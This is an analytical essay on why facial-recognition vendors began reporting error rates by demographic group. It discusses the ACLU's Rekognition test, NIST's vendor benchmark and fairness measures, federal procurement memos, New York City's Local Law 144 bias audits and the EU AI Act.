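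The 28 false matches were about 5% of 535 searches. People of colour made up 20% of Congress but nearly 40% of the false matches, so their false positive identification rate was about 10%, compared with 4% for white members. With only 28 errors, the ratio between these rates is very uncertain. The racial mix of the arrest photographs also matters, because false matches are more common between people of the same group. If the database had a disproportionate number of Black faces, Black members would have had more chances to be wrongly matched, even with an algorithm that treated all groups alike.

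Amazon answered that the ACLU had used the wrong threshold. By default, Rekognition declared a match at a confidence score of 80%. An Amazon spokesperson told Route Fifty that 80% was fine for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals", but that the company guided police to use at least 95% (*Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems*, 2018). In *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018), Wood, a general manager at AWS, then gave the recommended setting for police as 99%. Amazon repeated the test on a larger database at that threshold and found no false matches.

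Amazon was right that the threshold matters, but an investigator who gets no result at 99% may lower it. The ACLU replied that 80% was Amazon's default, that Amazon did not ask customers why they were using the service, and that its website used 80% in an example of verifying a user by face. Amazon recommended 99% to police but did not require it. The ACLU had therefore tested careless use of the product while Amazon tested careful use, and which result matters more depends on the threshold police departments actually set.

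In its January 2019 reply to Raji and Buolamwini, AWS reported its own test on more than 12,000 photographs, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups. AWS found no significant difference in gender classification. The groups were large enough to detect a gap anywhere near 31 points, so the newer version of Rekognition had probably improved greatly. But AWS published no error rates for each group and sorted people by ethnicity instead of skin type. AWS also said Rekognition could not be downloaded for testing outside its cloud, which was an obstacle to entering NIST's vendor test at the time. Outside audits like the ACLU's were therefore one of the few independent checks on the service.

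Testing the software on members of Congress probably helped the ACLU as much as the error rate did. A test on 535 ordinary people would have been just as informative about the software, but few of them could have got an answer from Amazon. John Lewis and Jimmy Gomez, two of the wrongly matched members, wrote to Amazon's chief executive on the day the results were published to demand a meeting. Three more, including Senator Edward Markey, sent questions about sales to police.

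### The 2020 halts to police sales

On 8 June 2020 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that the company would stop selling face recognition technology. Two days later Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its system, which it said might give Congress time to pass suitable rules (Fortune, 2020). Microsoft repeated that it would not let police use its product until there was a federal law. These decisions affected what police could buy, which went well beyond fixing an error rate.

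The strongest argument for crediting the audits is that campaigners had already singled out these companies. Buolamwini and Gebru had named IBM and Microsoft in *Gender Shades*, and the ACLU had tested Amazon. Shareholders who wanted Amazon to stop selling to police had cited *Gender Shades* in a letter, so by 2020 critics already had evidence and a specific demand.

The timing suggests that the immediate cause was the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021) notes that Amazon's announcement came at the height of those protests. Amazon had known about the ACLU's results for almost two years and had spent that time defending police use of Rekognition. By June 2020, selling to police had become more politically damaging, while the ACLU's results were unchanged. The audits may still have influenced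 what the companies offered in response, since a company under pressure over policing could have made many other concessions.

The halts have lasted, but their scope is narrower than it first appeared. IBM shut down its service and left the market. Amazon extended its moratorium indefinitely in May 2021, and AWS's service terms still included it in May 2026. The terms bar police departments from using the face comparison feature in criminal investigations, except in missing persons cases. Another clause sets conditions for "law enforcement agencies" that use the same feature in criminal investigations, such as training their staff and disclosing the use to the public, which suggests that the ban doesn't cover every such agency.

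Amazon's first announcement referred only to "police use". According to Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*, the limit to criminal investigations first appears in archived copies of Amazon's terms from 26 June 2020, sixteen days after the announcement. The magazine investigated because the US Department of Justice had disclosed in January 2024 that the FBI was using Rekognition. The disclosure described searching images for items such as weapons and nudity, and did not mention face recognition. Amazon denied that it had relaxed the moratorium, and the FBI would not say whether it had access to the face features.

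Other disputes concern buyers abroad. Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition* reported that a former employee has alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold Rekognition to UK law enforcement. Amazon says it has kept its promise. In November 2026 Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* relayed a Guardian report, based on leaked documents and military sources, that Israel's military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud in early 2024. If the report is accurate, Amazon's moratorium would not cover that use, because it applies only to police departments.

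The three announcements also did not bind specialist suppliers such as Cognitec, whose product Klare and colleagues had tested on mugshots in 2012. Only legislation could do that, and the federal rules that Amazon and Microsoft said they were waiting for have apparently not come. *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026) reports that lawmakers reintroduced a bill on 25 September 2026 to stop federal agencies from acquiring the technology. One of its sponsors is Markey, whom Rekognition had matched to an arrest photograph eight years earlier.

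## The case that a permanent government benchmark changed them

The public audits covered six companies and left out specialist suppliers such as Cognitec. More than 40 developers entered NIST's 2018 vendor test of one-to-many search, and NIST described them as a substantial majority of the industry.

That reach suggests another explanation for how disaggregated evaluation became routine. Vendors were already entering the test because customers considered the results. Once NIST began reporting error rates by group, it had results for most of the important products, and nobody had to persuade each company to run a study that might embarrass it.

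### How the test works

Entry is voluntary, free and open to developers from any country. Developers adapt their software to NIST's published programming interface, check it with a validation package and submit it, according to Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms*. NIST then feeds in photographs and records the output without examining how the algorithm works, so developers don't have to reveal trade secrets.

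Most of the photographs come from visa, immigration, border and police files, and developers never see them. In 2018 NIST made a partial exception by including a set of pictures from the internet, but it did not tell developers what was in the set.

NIST publishes the results for every algorithm under its developer's name. Developers agree to this when they enter, so they can't wait for a good score before going public. New results come out often. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (June 2019) was the sixteenth edition of the one-to-one report in two years. NIST runs each developer's two latest algorithms on every current test, including tests on any collection of photographs it has just acquired.

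Grother (2026) lists most of these features on a slide in *Face Recognition*, a talk from June, and adds that the benchmarks are neither certification nor procurement. NIST has recently become stricter about entry, however. Singal (2026) reported in October, in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*, that newcomers to the one-to-many test must first reach a minimum accuracy in one-to-one comparisons.

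This design avoids several disputes that weakened the audits. Amazon could object that the ACLU had picked the wrong threshold, but NIST sets every vendor's threshold by the same rule. A company could have downloaded the parliamentary portraits and tuned its classifier to them, which it can't do with NIST's visa photographs. The 2002 vendor test had also named companies and used images they had never seen, but it was a single event, whereas a vendor that did badly in 2017 knew NIST would soon publish another edition.

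The test has weaknesses. A developer that submits repeatedly can learn from its scores what works on NIST's photographs, even without seeing them. The algorithms are also prototypes that vendors may not sell, so a good result may not apply to the product a customer receives.

### What NIST found in 2019

The 189 algorithms in the December 2019 report came from 99 developers. Grother and colleagues use "false positive" for a wrong match in a one-to-one comparison or a search, and "false negative" for a failure to match two photographs of the same person. The largest differences between groups, by factors of 10 to more than 100, were in false positive rates, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

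In the best photographs, which came from applications for immigration benefits, false positives were most common among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common among Eastern Europeans. In American mugshots, false positive rates were highest for American Indians, a group the earlier studies had barely mentioned. Most algorithms also produced two to five times as many false positives for women as for men, and more for children and the elderly than for the middle-aged.

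Several algorithms from China reversed part of this pattern, with false positive rates on East Asian faces that were low and sometimes lower than on white faces. Grother and colleagues did not know what data had trained the algorithms, but they took the developer's location as a rough guide to it and thought the result might help to reduce the differences. If East Asian faces were simply harder to tell apart, the Chinese algorithms should have had the same trouble, so the result is also evidence against that explanation.

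False negatives depended more on the algorithm and the photograph. Some algorithms missed fewer than 0.5% of genuine matches and others more than 10%, so the choice of algorithm could matter more than the typical difference between groups. Black people had low false negative rates in mugshots, but in hurried photographs from border crossings the rates were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. Grother and colleagues attributed the contrast to image quality. Police take mugshots with a standard set-up designed to work for both dark and light skin, which border crossings lack.

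NIST could not detect any difference in false positives between groups for some one-to-many algorithms, developed by Idemia, NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and Real Networks. NEC's algorithm was also, on many measures, the most accurate that NIST had tested. One-to-many algorithms have an advantage here because they can use the whole database, while a one-to-one algorithm has only two photographs to compare. For example, if a face resembles hundreds of people in the database, a one-to-many algorithm can give less weight to each high score.

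Grother and colleagues refused to average results across algorithms, which they compared to averaging the temperatures in Montreal and Miami. Instead, they published more than 1,200 pages of charts, most of them covering one algorithm each. In Biometric Update's *NIST's Patrick Grother on bias, biometrics evolution*, Grother recalled that interviewers often began by saying face recognition was biased, and that the natural reply was to ask which algorithm they meant. A buyer willing to search the charts could check a particular product for bias.

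### NIST's motives and the vendors' incentives

Grother and colleagues wrote the report partly in response to outside criticism, citing *The Perpetual Line-Up*, recent studies of recognition algorithms and the work on gender classifiers, including *Gender Shades*. They wanted to inform policymakers, developers and the people who run face recognition systems.

Public criticism may have caused some of NIST's testing by demographic group, which complicates the case for the benchmark. NIST began regularly reporting results by group in 2017, before *Gender Shades* but within about a year of the Georgetown researchers' complaint that it had hardly ever tested for racial bias. But the critics could not have done the testing themselves, because they had neither millions of government photographs nor an arrangement for vendors to submit their algorithms.

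NIST also intended its regular results by demographic group to encourage vendors to reduce the differences. By the end of 2019, Grother and colleagues could say only that this may have worked in some cases. They explained that one of developers' main incentives was to reduce false negatives overall. A company could therefore improve its standing while its algorithm still mistook one West African for another a hundred times as often as it mistook one Eastern European for another. NIST planned to start reporting accuracy in a way that would push developers towards roughly equal false positive rates across groups.

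Large differences thus remained after two and a half years of frequent, named results. NIST's explanation was that vendors worked on the figure customers used to compare them, which was an overall error rate. Supporters of public naming could reply that hardly anyone outside the industry read the results, and that may be right, but NIST's explanation is simpler.

### Turning many error rates into one number

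NIST needed a way to rank algorithms on differences between groups to make those differences part of the competition. Its one-to-one table covers 50 groups, and few buyers will compare 50 error rates for each of several hundred algorithms. In 2021, Biometric Update's *NIST plans for further biometrics bias evaluation unveiled in EAB webinar* described two early attempts, a "fairness discrepancy rate" from the Swiss research institute Idiap and NIST's own "Inequity Measure". According to Biometric Update, NIST's July 2022 draft of Interagency Report 8429 compared several measures and found none perfectly suited to the job.

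The choice matters a great deal. Suppose an algorithm has false match rates of 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.001 for three groups.

- **Worst over best** divides the highest rate by the lowest: 0.001 / 0.00001 = 100.
- **Worst over geometric mean** uses the cube root of the three rates multiplied together, which is 0.0001: 0.001 / 0.0001 = 10.
- **Worst over arithmetic mean** uses the ordinary average, which is 0.00037: 0.001 / 0.00037 = 2.7.

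A vendor could truthfully describe the same results as a hundredfold, tenfold or less than threefold difference.

Dividing the worst group's error rate by the arithmetic mean gives the smallest figure because the worst rate dominates that mean. With three groups, this ratio can never exceed three. If the third group's rate rose tenfold to 0.01, the ratio would increase only from 2.7 to about 3.0, while worst over geometric mean would increase from 10 to 46 and worst over best from 100 to 1,000.

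The geometric mean works better when rates differ by factors of ten, but it fails when a group has no errors, because a single zero makes the mean zero and the ratio undefined. This is a practical problem because a tester may see no false matches when an algorithm is accurate or a group is small.

NIST also lists two measures that use every group's error rate. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, is 0 when all groups have the same rate and approaches 1 as the errors concentrate in one group. The other measure is the average distance of the groups' rates from their geometric mean on a base-10 logarithmic scale.

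The next table compares the algorithm from the example, here called P, with two other invented algorithms. The Gini figures use the standard formula, without correction for the small number of groups.

| | Algorithm P | Algorithm Q | Algorithm R |
|---|---|---|---|
| False match rate, group 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| False match rate, group 2 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| False match rate, group 3 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
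| Worst over best | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Worst over geometric mean | 10 | 4.6 | 1 |
| Worst over arithmetic mean | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Logarithmic spread | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0 |

Q makes ten times as many false matches as P for group 2 and is no better for any other group. Yet it looks fairer than P on three of the five measures and ties on a fourth, and only the logarithmic spread favours P. R gets a perfect score on all five because its error rate for every group equals P's rate for its worst group. NIST recognised this problem in the 2022 draft. Biometric Update reported that the agency did not want to suggest that an algorithm with a near-zero error rate for one group and a low rate for another was worse than one that was less accurate for both.

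NIST's table reduces the problem in two ways. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give the same overall false match rate, so R would have to run at a stricter setting and would probably reject more genuine matches. The table also includes each algorithm's false non-match rate, so readers can start with the more accurate ones. But which of two accurate algorithms is fairer can still depend on the measure.

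An international standard has since narrowed the choice of measure but not settled it. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, slides last updated in December 2025, explains that the 2024 standard requires both worst over geometric mean and the Gini coefficient. Both give Q a lower score than P in the invented example, so a lower score on both does not guarantee a better algorithm. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, October 2026) described research by the testing company Fime and academic partners which found that no single measure could reliably assess demographic bias. Anyone who wants to certify an algorithm as fair, or write a limit into a contract, first has to decide which kind of unfairness matters most.

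### What vendors advertise

Vendors pay close attention to NIST's results because their customers do. NIST testing is often what Biometric Update calls "table stakes" for public and private contracts, and sometimes an explicit requirement. The American vendor ROC (2025) announced "record-setting results" and a place among the world's most accurate algorithms. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top performance in the one-to-many test. NIST states in its reports that naming a product does not imply endorsement.

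Vendors also advertise their results by group. Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms* reported the company's claim that it had the most equal false match rates of the 100 most accurate one-to-one algorithms. Paravision, an American vendor, instead advertised its false match rate for the group where that rate was highest. According to Biometric Update's *Paravision emphasizes importance of FMR Max in fight against biometric bias*, the company compared itself with the 25 vendors that had the lowest overall false non-match rates in June 2024, and the next best vendor's figure was more than five times as high as Paravision's.

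Paravision's measure has the advantage that R would not score well on it by treating everyone equally badly. It also shows buyers how often an algorithm will mistake one person for another in the group it serves worst. But Paravision had an obvious reason to promote a measure on which it led by so much.

Corsight's results show how the choice of groups to compare can make an algorithm look fairer. In July 2022 the company announced that its algorithm had achieved an equal false match rate for men and women between the Black and white test groups. Biometric Update's article on the announcement also gave the ratio of the worst group's error rate to the geometric mean across all of NIST's groups. That ratio was 1.01 for false non-matches, close to perfect equality, but 20.63 for false matches. The announcement and the ratios can both be true, because the announcement compared only some of the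 groups.

This marketing is good evidence that the benchmark changed what vendors compete on, though not that their products treat people equally. In 2016, engineers at two leading companies could not point to any test for racial bias. Within about eight years, vendors were arguing in public over whose algorithm had the smallest demographic differentials and which statistic best showed it. In August 2026, *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reported that the leading algorithms had become so similar on standard tests that competition was moving towards demographics, difficult photographs and performance in operation.

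### The latest results

The differences have not disappeared. In the July 2022 results, the ratio of the worst group's false match rate to the geometric mean across groups ranged from just over 6 to more than 300, while almost all the equivalent ratios for false non-matches were between 1 and 2. Grother (2024) listed false positives across demographic groups as a problem many developers had not solved. NIST's September 2026 one-to-one update brought new leaders on several benchmarks, but Singal reported that demographic disparities persisted.

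A chart in Grother's June 2026 slides shows such a disparity for one recent algorithm from the vendor Innovatrics. The chart covers men aged 20 to 35 at NIST's usual threshold, which gives an overall false match rate of about 1 in 33,000.

| Both men born in | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 |

The algorithm falsely matched two men from Ghana about 15 times as often as two men from Poland. It falsely matched a man from Poland with a man from Ghana only about once in a million comparisons.

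NIST now publishes a similar breakdown for one-to-many search. It builds a database of about 350,000 people from border photographs, then searches it with 858,098 better-quality photographs from application offices. Both sets cover men and women born in East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe. In an example NIST uses to explain its table of results, the false positive identification rate is about 200 times as high for East Asian women, and about 19 times as high for West African women, as for Eastern European women.

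Those multiples need care, because the database does not contain equal numbers from each group. It has 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. A woman from a larger group has more potential lookalikes in it. If false matches occur mostly within a group and rise in proportion to its size, a rough correction gives:

East Asian women: 200 × (27,994 / 94,115) ≈ 60

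West African women: 19 × (27,994 / 10,675) ≈ 50

On that assumption, the algorithm is about as likely to confuse two West African women as two East Asian women, although the raw figures make the second error look ten times worse. The raw multiple of 19 would be badly misleading for a police force whose database consisted largely of West Africans. NIST warns that the rates do not generalise to other databases.

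The benchmark made publishing results by group routine for one-to-one algorithms, which audits of a few companies never did. Its effect on the products is less certain. Some vendors have cut the gaps in error rates between groups to a fraction of their competitors', which suggests that the rest could do better, and the public table gives them a commercial reason to try. But NIST introduced its summary measures while the press, campaigners and legislators were also focused on the problem, so a vendor that improved after 2022 might have been responding to any of them.

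### Small error rates and large databases

The Security Industry Association reads NIST's results more optimistically. Its *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* argues that facial recognition performs far better across racial groups than the public has heard, that the most accurate algorithms had "undetectable" differences between groups, and that important US government programmes use those algorithms. A hundredfold difference can also sound worse than it is. If a phone wrongly unlocks for 1 stranger in 10 million from one group and 1 in 100,000 from another, very few owners in either group will ever notice.

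In 2019, NIST found that some search algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives between demographic groups. Grother and colleagues expected more accurate algorithms to have smaller differences because they make fewer errors of every kind. But the typical product did not match the best search algorithms, and NIST found that differences in one-to-one algorithms usually carried over to search.

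Tiny error rates also add up in a large search. NIST notes that, at strict thresholds, an algorithm that compares a face with each database entry separately has a false positive identification rate of roughly its false match rate times the number of people in the database. Suppose a street camera checks passers-by against a watchlist with 1,000 people from each of two groups, and false matches happen only within a group. The false match rates are the same as in the phone example, 1 in 10 million for one group and 1 in 100,000 for the other. If 20,000 people from each group walk past in a day, the camera will raise about 2 false alerts for the first group and about 200 for the second. For the people the police stop, the ratio between the groups matters more than how small the original rates were.

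Conditions in the field can also be worse than in the test. NIST's 2019 report did not use surveillance video or pictures from the internet, which are common sources in police work. Poor photographs can cause false matches as well as hide genuine ones. Grother shows that comparing an ordinary portrait with a face only 32 pixels by 24 can produce a high similarity score for two different people, and that false matches increase when the head is turned away from the camera. A threshold that gives 1 false match in a million with passport photographs may give many more with stills from a shop's camera.

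Some customers also don't have the algorithms at the top of the table. Grother lists the continued use of old algorithms as a risk and urges operators to update regularly because the technology has improved so much. A police department with a ten-year-old system does not benefit from its vendor's latest result. It may also be unable to find a recent score for its own version, since NIST does not normally run a developer's older algorithms on new photographs.

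The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* draws on the same NIST tests as the industry but recommends restricting face recognition where its potential harms outweigh its benefits. The two readings differ mainly over what a customer should do with an algorithm that is very accurate in NIST's tests but will be used in other conditions. Grother and colleagues recommended that customers measure the accuracy of the actual algorithm on the images it would have to handle, perhaps with help from a testing laboratory, but NIST had no power to require this.

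## The case that purchasing rules and reporting laws changed them

NIST can't make vendors enter its test or make customers read the results. But a large customer can refuse to buy from vendors that skip the test, and a legislature can fine companies that don't publish their results. According to this explanation, companies measure error rates by group only when a contract or law requires it.

That fits the years of neglect fairly well, when San Francisco's police didn't ask for results by race and two leading vendors had none. It also helps explain why so many companies enter NIST's test. The FBI runs one of the world's largest collections of biometric records, and Biometric Update's *FBI looking at biometric matching algorithms for NGI, issues RFI* reported that the bureau would consider only vendors that had submitted their algorithms to NIST by 31 January 2025. The FBI also expected the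 software vendors sold to be as accurate as the versions they submitted. It apparently didn't ask for results by demographic group, but NIST publishes them anyway for face recognition vendors that enter its test.

Formal rules on testing by group came too late to have started the competition over demographic results. Vendors were already advertising those results in 2022, a year before the first of the federal rules below. The argument is therefore stronger if it rests on customers' general reliance on NIST, with the written rules as a later attempt to make buyers ask for more.

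### What US agencies had to test

In September 2023 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), whose agencies check faces at airports and borders, issued Directive 026-11. The directive required DHS to test all its uses of face recognition for unintended bias and for disparate impact, which means worse outcomes for one group even if nobody intended them. DHS also had to review its existing uses and repeat the testing periodically.

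The directive led to a public report on 17 January 2025. DHS reviewed eight priority uses and analysed demographic differentials where it could, according to Biometric Update's *DHS releases comprehensive report on use of face biometric systems*. Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025) reported that the airport systems matched live faces to identity documents more than 99% of the time overall, but 98% of the time for Black volunteers, the lowest rate of any group. The error rate was therefore about 2% for Black volunteers and under 1% overall. These figures cover only false non-matches, so the gap in false matches could be quite different.

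The directive disappeared from the DHS website shortly after 14 February 2025, less than a month after President Trump took office. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website* (2025) notes that the department's page about it is labeled "archived content". Removal from the website alone doesn't rescind the directive, but outsiders can no longer tell whether DHS staff still have to follow it.

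The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, had meanwhile gone further in its March memo *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The memo covered "rights-impacting" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions about people's rights, opportunities or access to services. OMB presumed that this category included face matching by law enforcement and one-to-many searches in public places.

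By 1 December 2024, agencies had to test each such system in real-world conditions for significant differences in performance across demographic groups. They had to reduce differences that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. If an agency couldn't adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the system for its decisions. Agencies had to repeat real-world testing at least once a year and after any significant modification. They had to test a system even if the vendor kept its code as a trade secret, because they could still query the system and observe its outputs.

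The memo had obvious limits. OMB did not define a "significant" difference, an agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement that would impede critical operations, and the memo exempted national security systems. It did not cover city or state police.

In September 2024, OMB's *M-24-18* extended the testing duties to contracts. Where appropriate, vendors had to give agencies the results of demographic testing. Agencies had to use their own data for independent evaluations and, as far as practicable, keep those data from the vendor. Contracts could not prohibit agencies from disclosing test results. For face recognition, OMB told agencies to make sure that contracts addressed accuracy across groups in operational tests. Agencies also had to make sure that vendors submitted their systems to NIST "where practicable", which came close to making NIST's test a condition of selling face recognition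 to the federal government.

OMB replaced the March 2024 memo on 3 April 2025, about four months after the memo's deadline for testing by demographic group. The law firm summary *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* records that OMB dropped the purchasing memo at the same time. Four months is too short to show whether the rules would have changed what vendors built.

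Under OMB's 2025 memo, agencies must still test AI before deployment, assess its potential impact on civil rights and stop using systems that don't comply with the minimum practices. OMB still presumes that face matching by law enforcement is high-impact. But it no longer explicitly requires agencies to compare performance across demographic groups. Instead, they must monitor, "where feasible", for adverse impacts, including any that may violate civil rights law. Small pilot programmes are exempt.

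Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, compared the two versions and were struck mainly by how much had survived. The list of covered uses, the chief AI officers and the duty to stop using non-compliant systems all remained, though the words "equity" and "bias" disappeared. Friedler contributed to the 2024 memo and so has some stake in its legacy, but the comparison matches the texts.

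The lost wording probably matters more for face recognition than for many other uses. Differences in false match rates are usually disparate impact, because developers don't intend them. Friedler and Selbst point out that President Trump has also ordered the government to stop recognising disparate impact as a theory of discrimination. An agency could therefore find a tenfold difference between groups, conclude that it breaks no law the administration recognises, and keep using the system.

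The requirements that remain in late 2026 are mostly procedural. The deadline for agencies to document the new minimum practices passed in April, and a companion memo requires contracts for high-impact uses to comply with them. Agencies may still break their results down by group, which NIST's table makes easier, but the 2025 memo doesn't explicitly require them to.

### Old software under contract

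A buyer has the most influence before it signs a contract. Afterwards, it can end up using outdated software, as Britain's Home Office did. The National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm that searches the Police National Database and found that its error rates differed between demographic groups. The software it tested was version 5.5 of a Cognitec product, released in 2020. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reported that the current version was 5.9.

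Cognitec told the publication that its upgrades since 2020 had improved accuracy and significantly reduced bias, and that it had replaced the technology that finds faces in a photograph. A vendor has an incentive to blame an old version, but NIST's results also show improvement. Cognitec's false match rate for the group with the most errors, West African women aged 65 and over, fell from 1.9% in 2018 to 0.5% for an algorithm it submitted in 2024. Cognitec says that algorithm falls between the Home Office's version and the current one.

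Updating would have reduced the problem but not removed it, since a false match rate of 0.5% is still more than 150 times the overall rate that NIST uses to set its thresholds. The improvement was available, but people whose faces the police searched did not benefit from it.

Police in New South Wales, Australia, went much longer without an update. They licensed a Cognitec algorithm in 2011, six years before NIST began regular reporting by group, and were still using the same version in 2025, when they replaced it with their own adaptation of open-source software without giving an official reason. NIST will have results for the replacement only if somebody submits it.

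These cases don't fit well with the view that buyers drive improvement. Cognitec apparently responded to pressure to reduce its demographic differentials, but two of its customers kept using software that predated much of that work. Biometric Update suggested that vendors or regulators might require contracts to limit how long a customer can use a given version. In its 2024 purchasing memo, OMB instead suggested terms that would make vendors meet performance standards before deploying a new version, or return to the old one if the new one failed. Those terms protect an agency from a bad update but don't help an agency whose software is never updated.

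### What a New York bias audit computes

Reporting laws can reach private companies that no government agency buys from. The best-documented example is New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, which was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for jobs or promotion must hire an independent auditor every year, post the results on its website and notify applicants. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

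The audit's main figure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. In an invented example, a tool screens 600 applicants:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
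| White men | 200 | 60 | 30% | 1.00 |
| White women | 200 | 54 | 27% | 0.90 |
| Black men | 100 | 26 | 26% | 0.87 |
| Black women | 100 | 21 | 21% | 0.70 |

American regulators and courts often use the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb. A ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and deserves a closer look. In this example, the ratio is 0.87 for women compared with men and 0.82 for Black applicants compared with white applicants, so an audit by sex alone or race alone would find nothing below 0.8. Local Law 144 also requires ratios for combinations of sex and race, which reveal the low figure for Black women.

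But an impact ratio compares only the rates at which groups are selected, so it can miss differences in their error rates. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, 50 of each are qualified, and the tool selects 25 of each. The impact ratio is a perfect 1. If all the selected men are qualified but only 10 of the selected women are, the tool has rejected 50% of the qualified men and 80% of the qualified women. To measure this difference, the auditor would have to know who was qualified, which is much harder to find out than who was selected.

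The city also lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids ratios based on a handful of people, but as a result the early published audits omitted a fifth of the possible ratios, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

### Who complied

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how many employers had obeyed the law. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as a determined applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

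The 95% without a posted audit may not have broken the law, because Local Law 144 applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of human staff. Two employers can use identical software and only one may need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. An employer without a posted audit might use no such tool, use one outside the law's scope, or be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders can't tell which explanation applies, so they can't count the employers that break the law.

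When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the law was only a few months old, so the figures may not hold for the whole city. By early November 2024 at least 116 audits were public, still few for a city of that size.

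The published results look suspiciously good. Of 386 impact ratios, only nine were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer in New York took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8, though the reason is unknown.

Employers have a rational motive for hiding bad results. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so a low ratio doesn't break any city rule, but it could help someone bring a discrimination case under federal law. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for failing to post at $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day. A federal case or private lawsuit can cost far more, so a company's lawyers could reasonably advise it to risk the fine.

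The risk of a fine turned out to be small. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's first two years of enforcement. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reported, and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance checks. According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit.

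State auditors found 17 possible breaches of Local Law 144 among 32 companies, while the city's own review of the same companies had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. *NYC Local Law 144*, by the hiring software company Bryq, reports that the city department enforcing the law identified no violations. Both could be right if the single case never became a formal finding. Either way, the department missed most of the possible breaches the auditors found, which suggests that the low compliance in 2023 was not simply due to employers falling outside the law's scope. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department has committed to adopting most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

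### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts the main testing duties for "high-risk" uses on developers. These uses include hiring tools and remote biometric identification, such as searching for faces in a crowd. Developers must check their data for possible biases and record in their technical documentation how accurate the system is for the specific groups of people it is meant for. Their instructions to customers must also cover performance for those groups "when appropriate". Under strict conditions, the Act lets developers process sensitive data such as race to detect and correct bias, which removes part of the legal obstacle European companies faced.

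The Act sets no limit on how much accuracy may differ between groups, and there is no compliance record yet. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for these uses.

### Who triggers the duty, who gets the results and when testing recurs

The rules differ most in three design choices:

| Rule | Who decides whether it applies | Who receives the results | When testing recurs |
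|---|---|---|---|
| FBI's request to vendors | The FBI | The public, through NIST | Not specified |
| OMB's 2024 memo | The agency, starting from OMB's list of uses | The agency | Yearly and after significant changes |
| OMB's 2025 memo | The agency, starting from OMB's list of uses | The agency | Periodically and after significant changes |
| Local Law 144 | The employer | The public, on the employer's website | Yearly |
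| EU AI Act | The developer, starting from the Act's list of uses | Customers, and regulators on request | After substantial changes |

The FBI's requirement was harder to avoid than Local Law 144 because vendors could not exempt themselves. Any vendor that wanted the FBI's business had to enter NIST's testing, and the FBI could easily check whether it had. Under Local Law 144, a New York employer could decide that it was exempt without telling anyone. The federal memos and the AI Act fall in between, because they list the uses they cover and require anyone who claims an exception to write down the reasons. The AI Act also denies that exception to systems that profile people, so most software that scores job applicants should still be covered.

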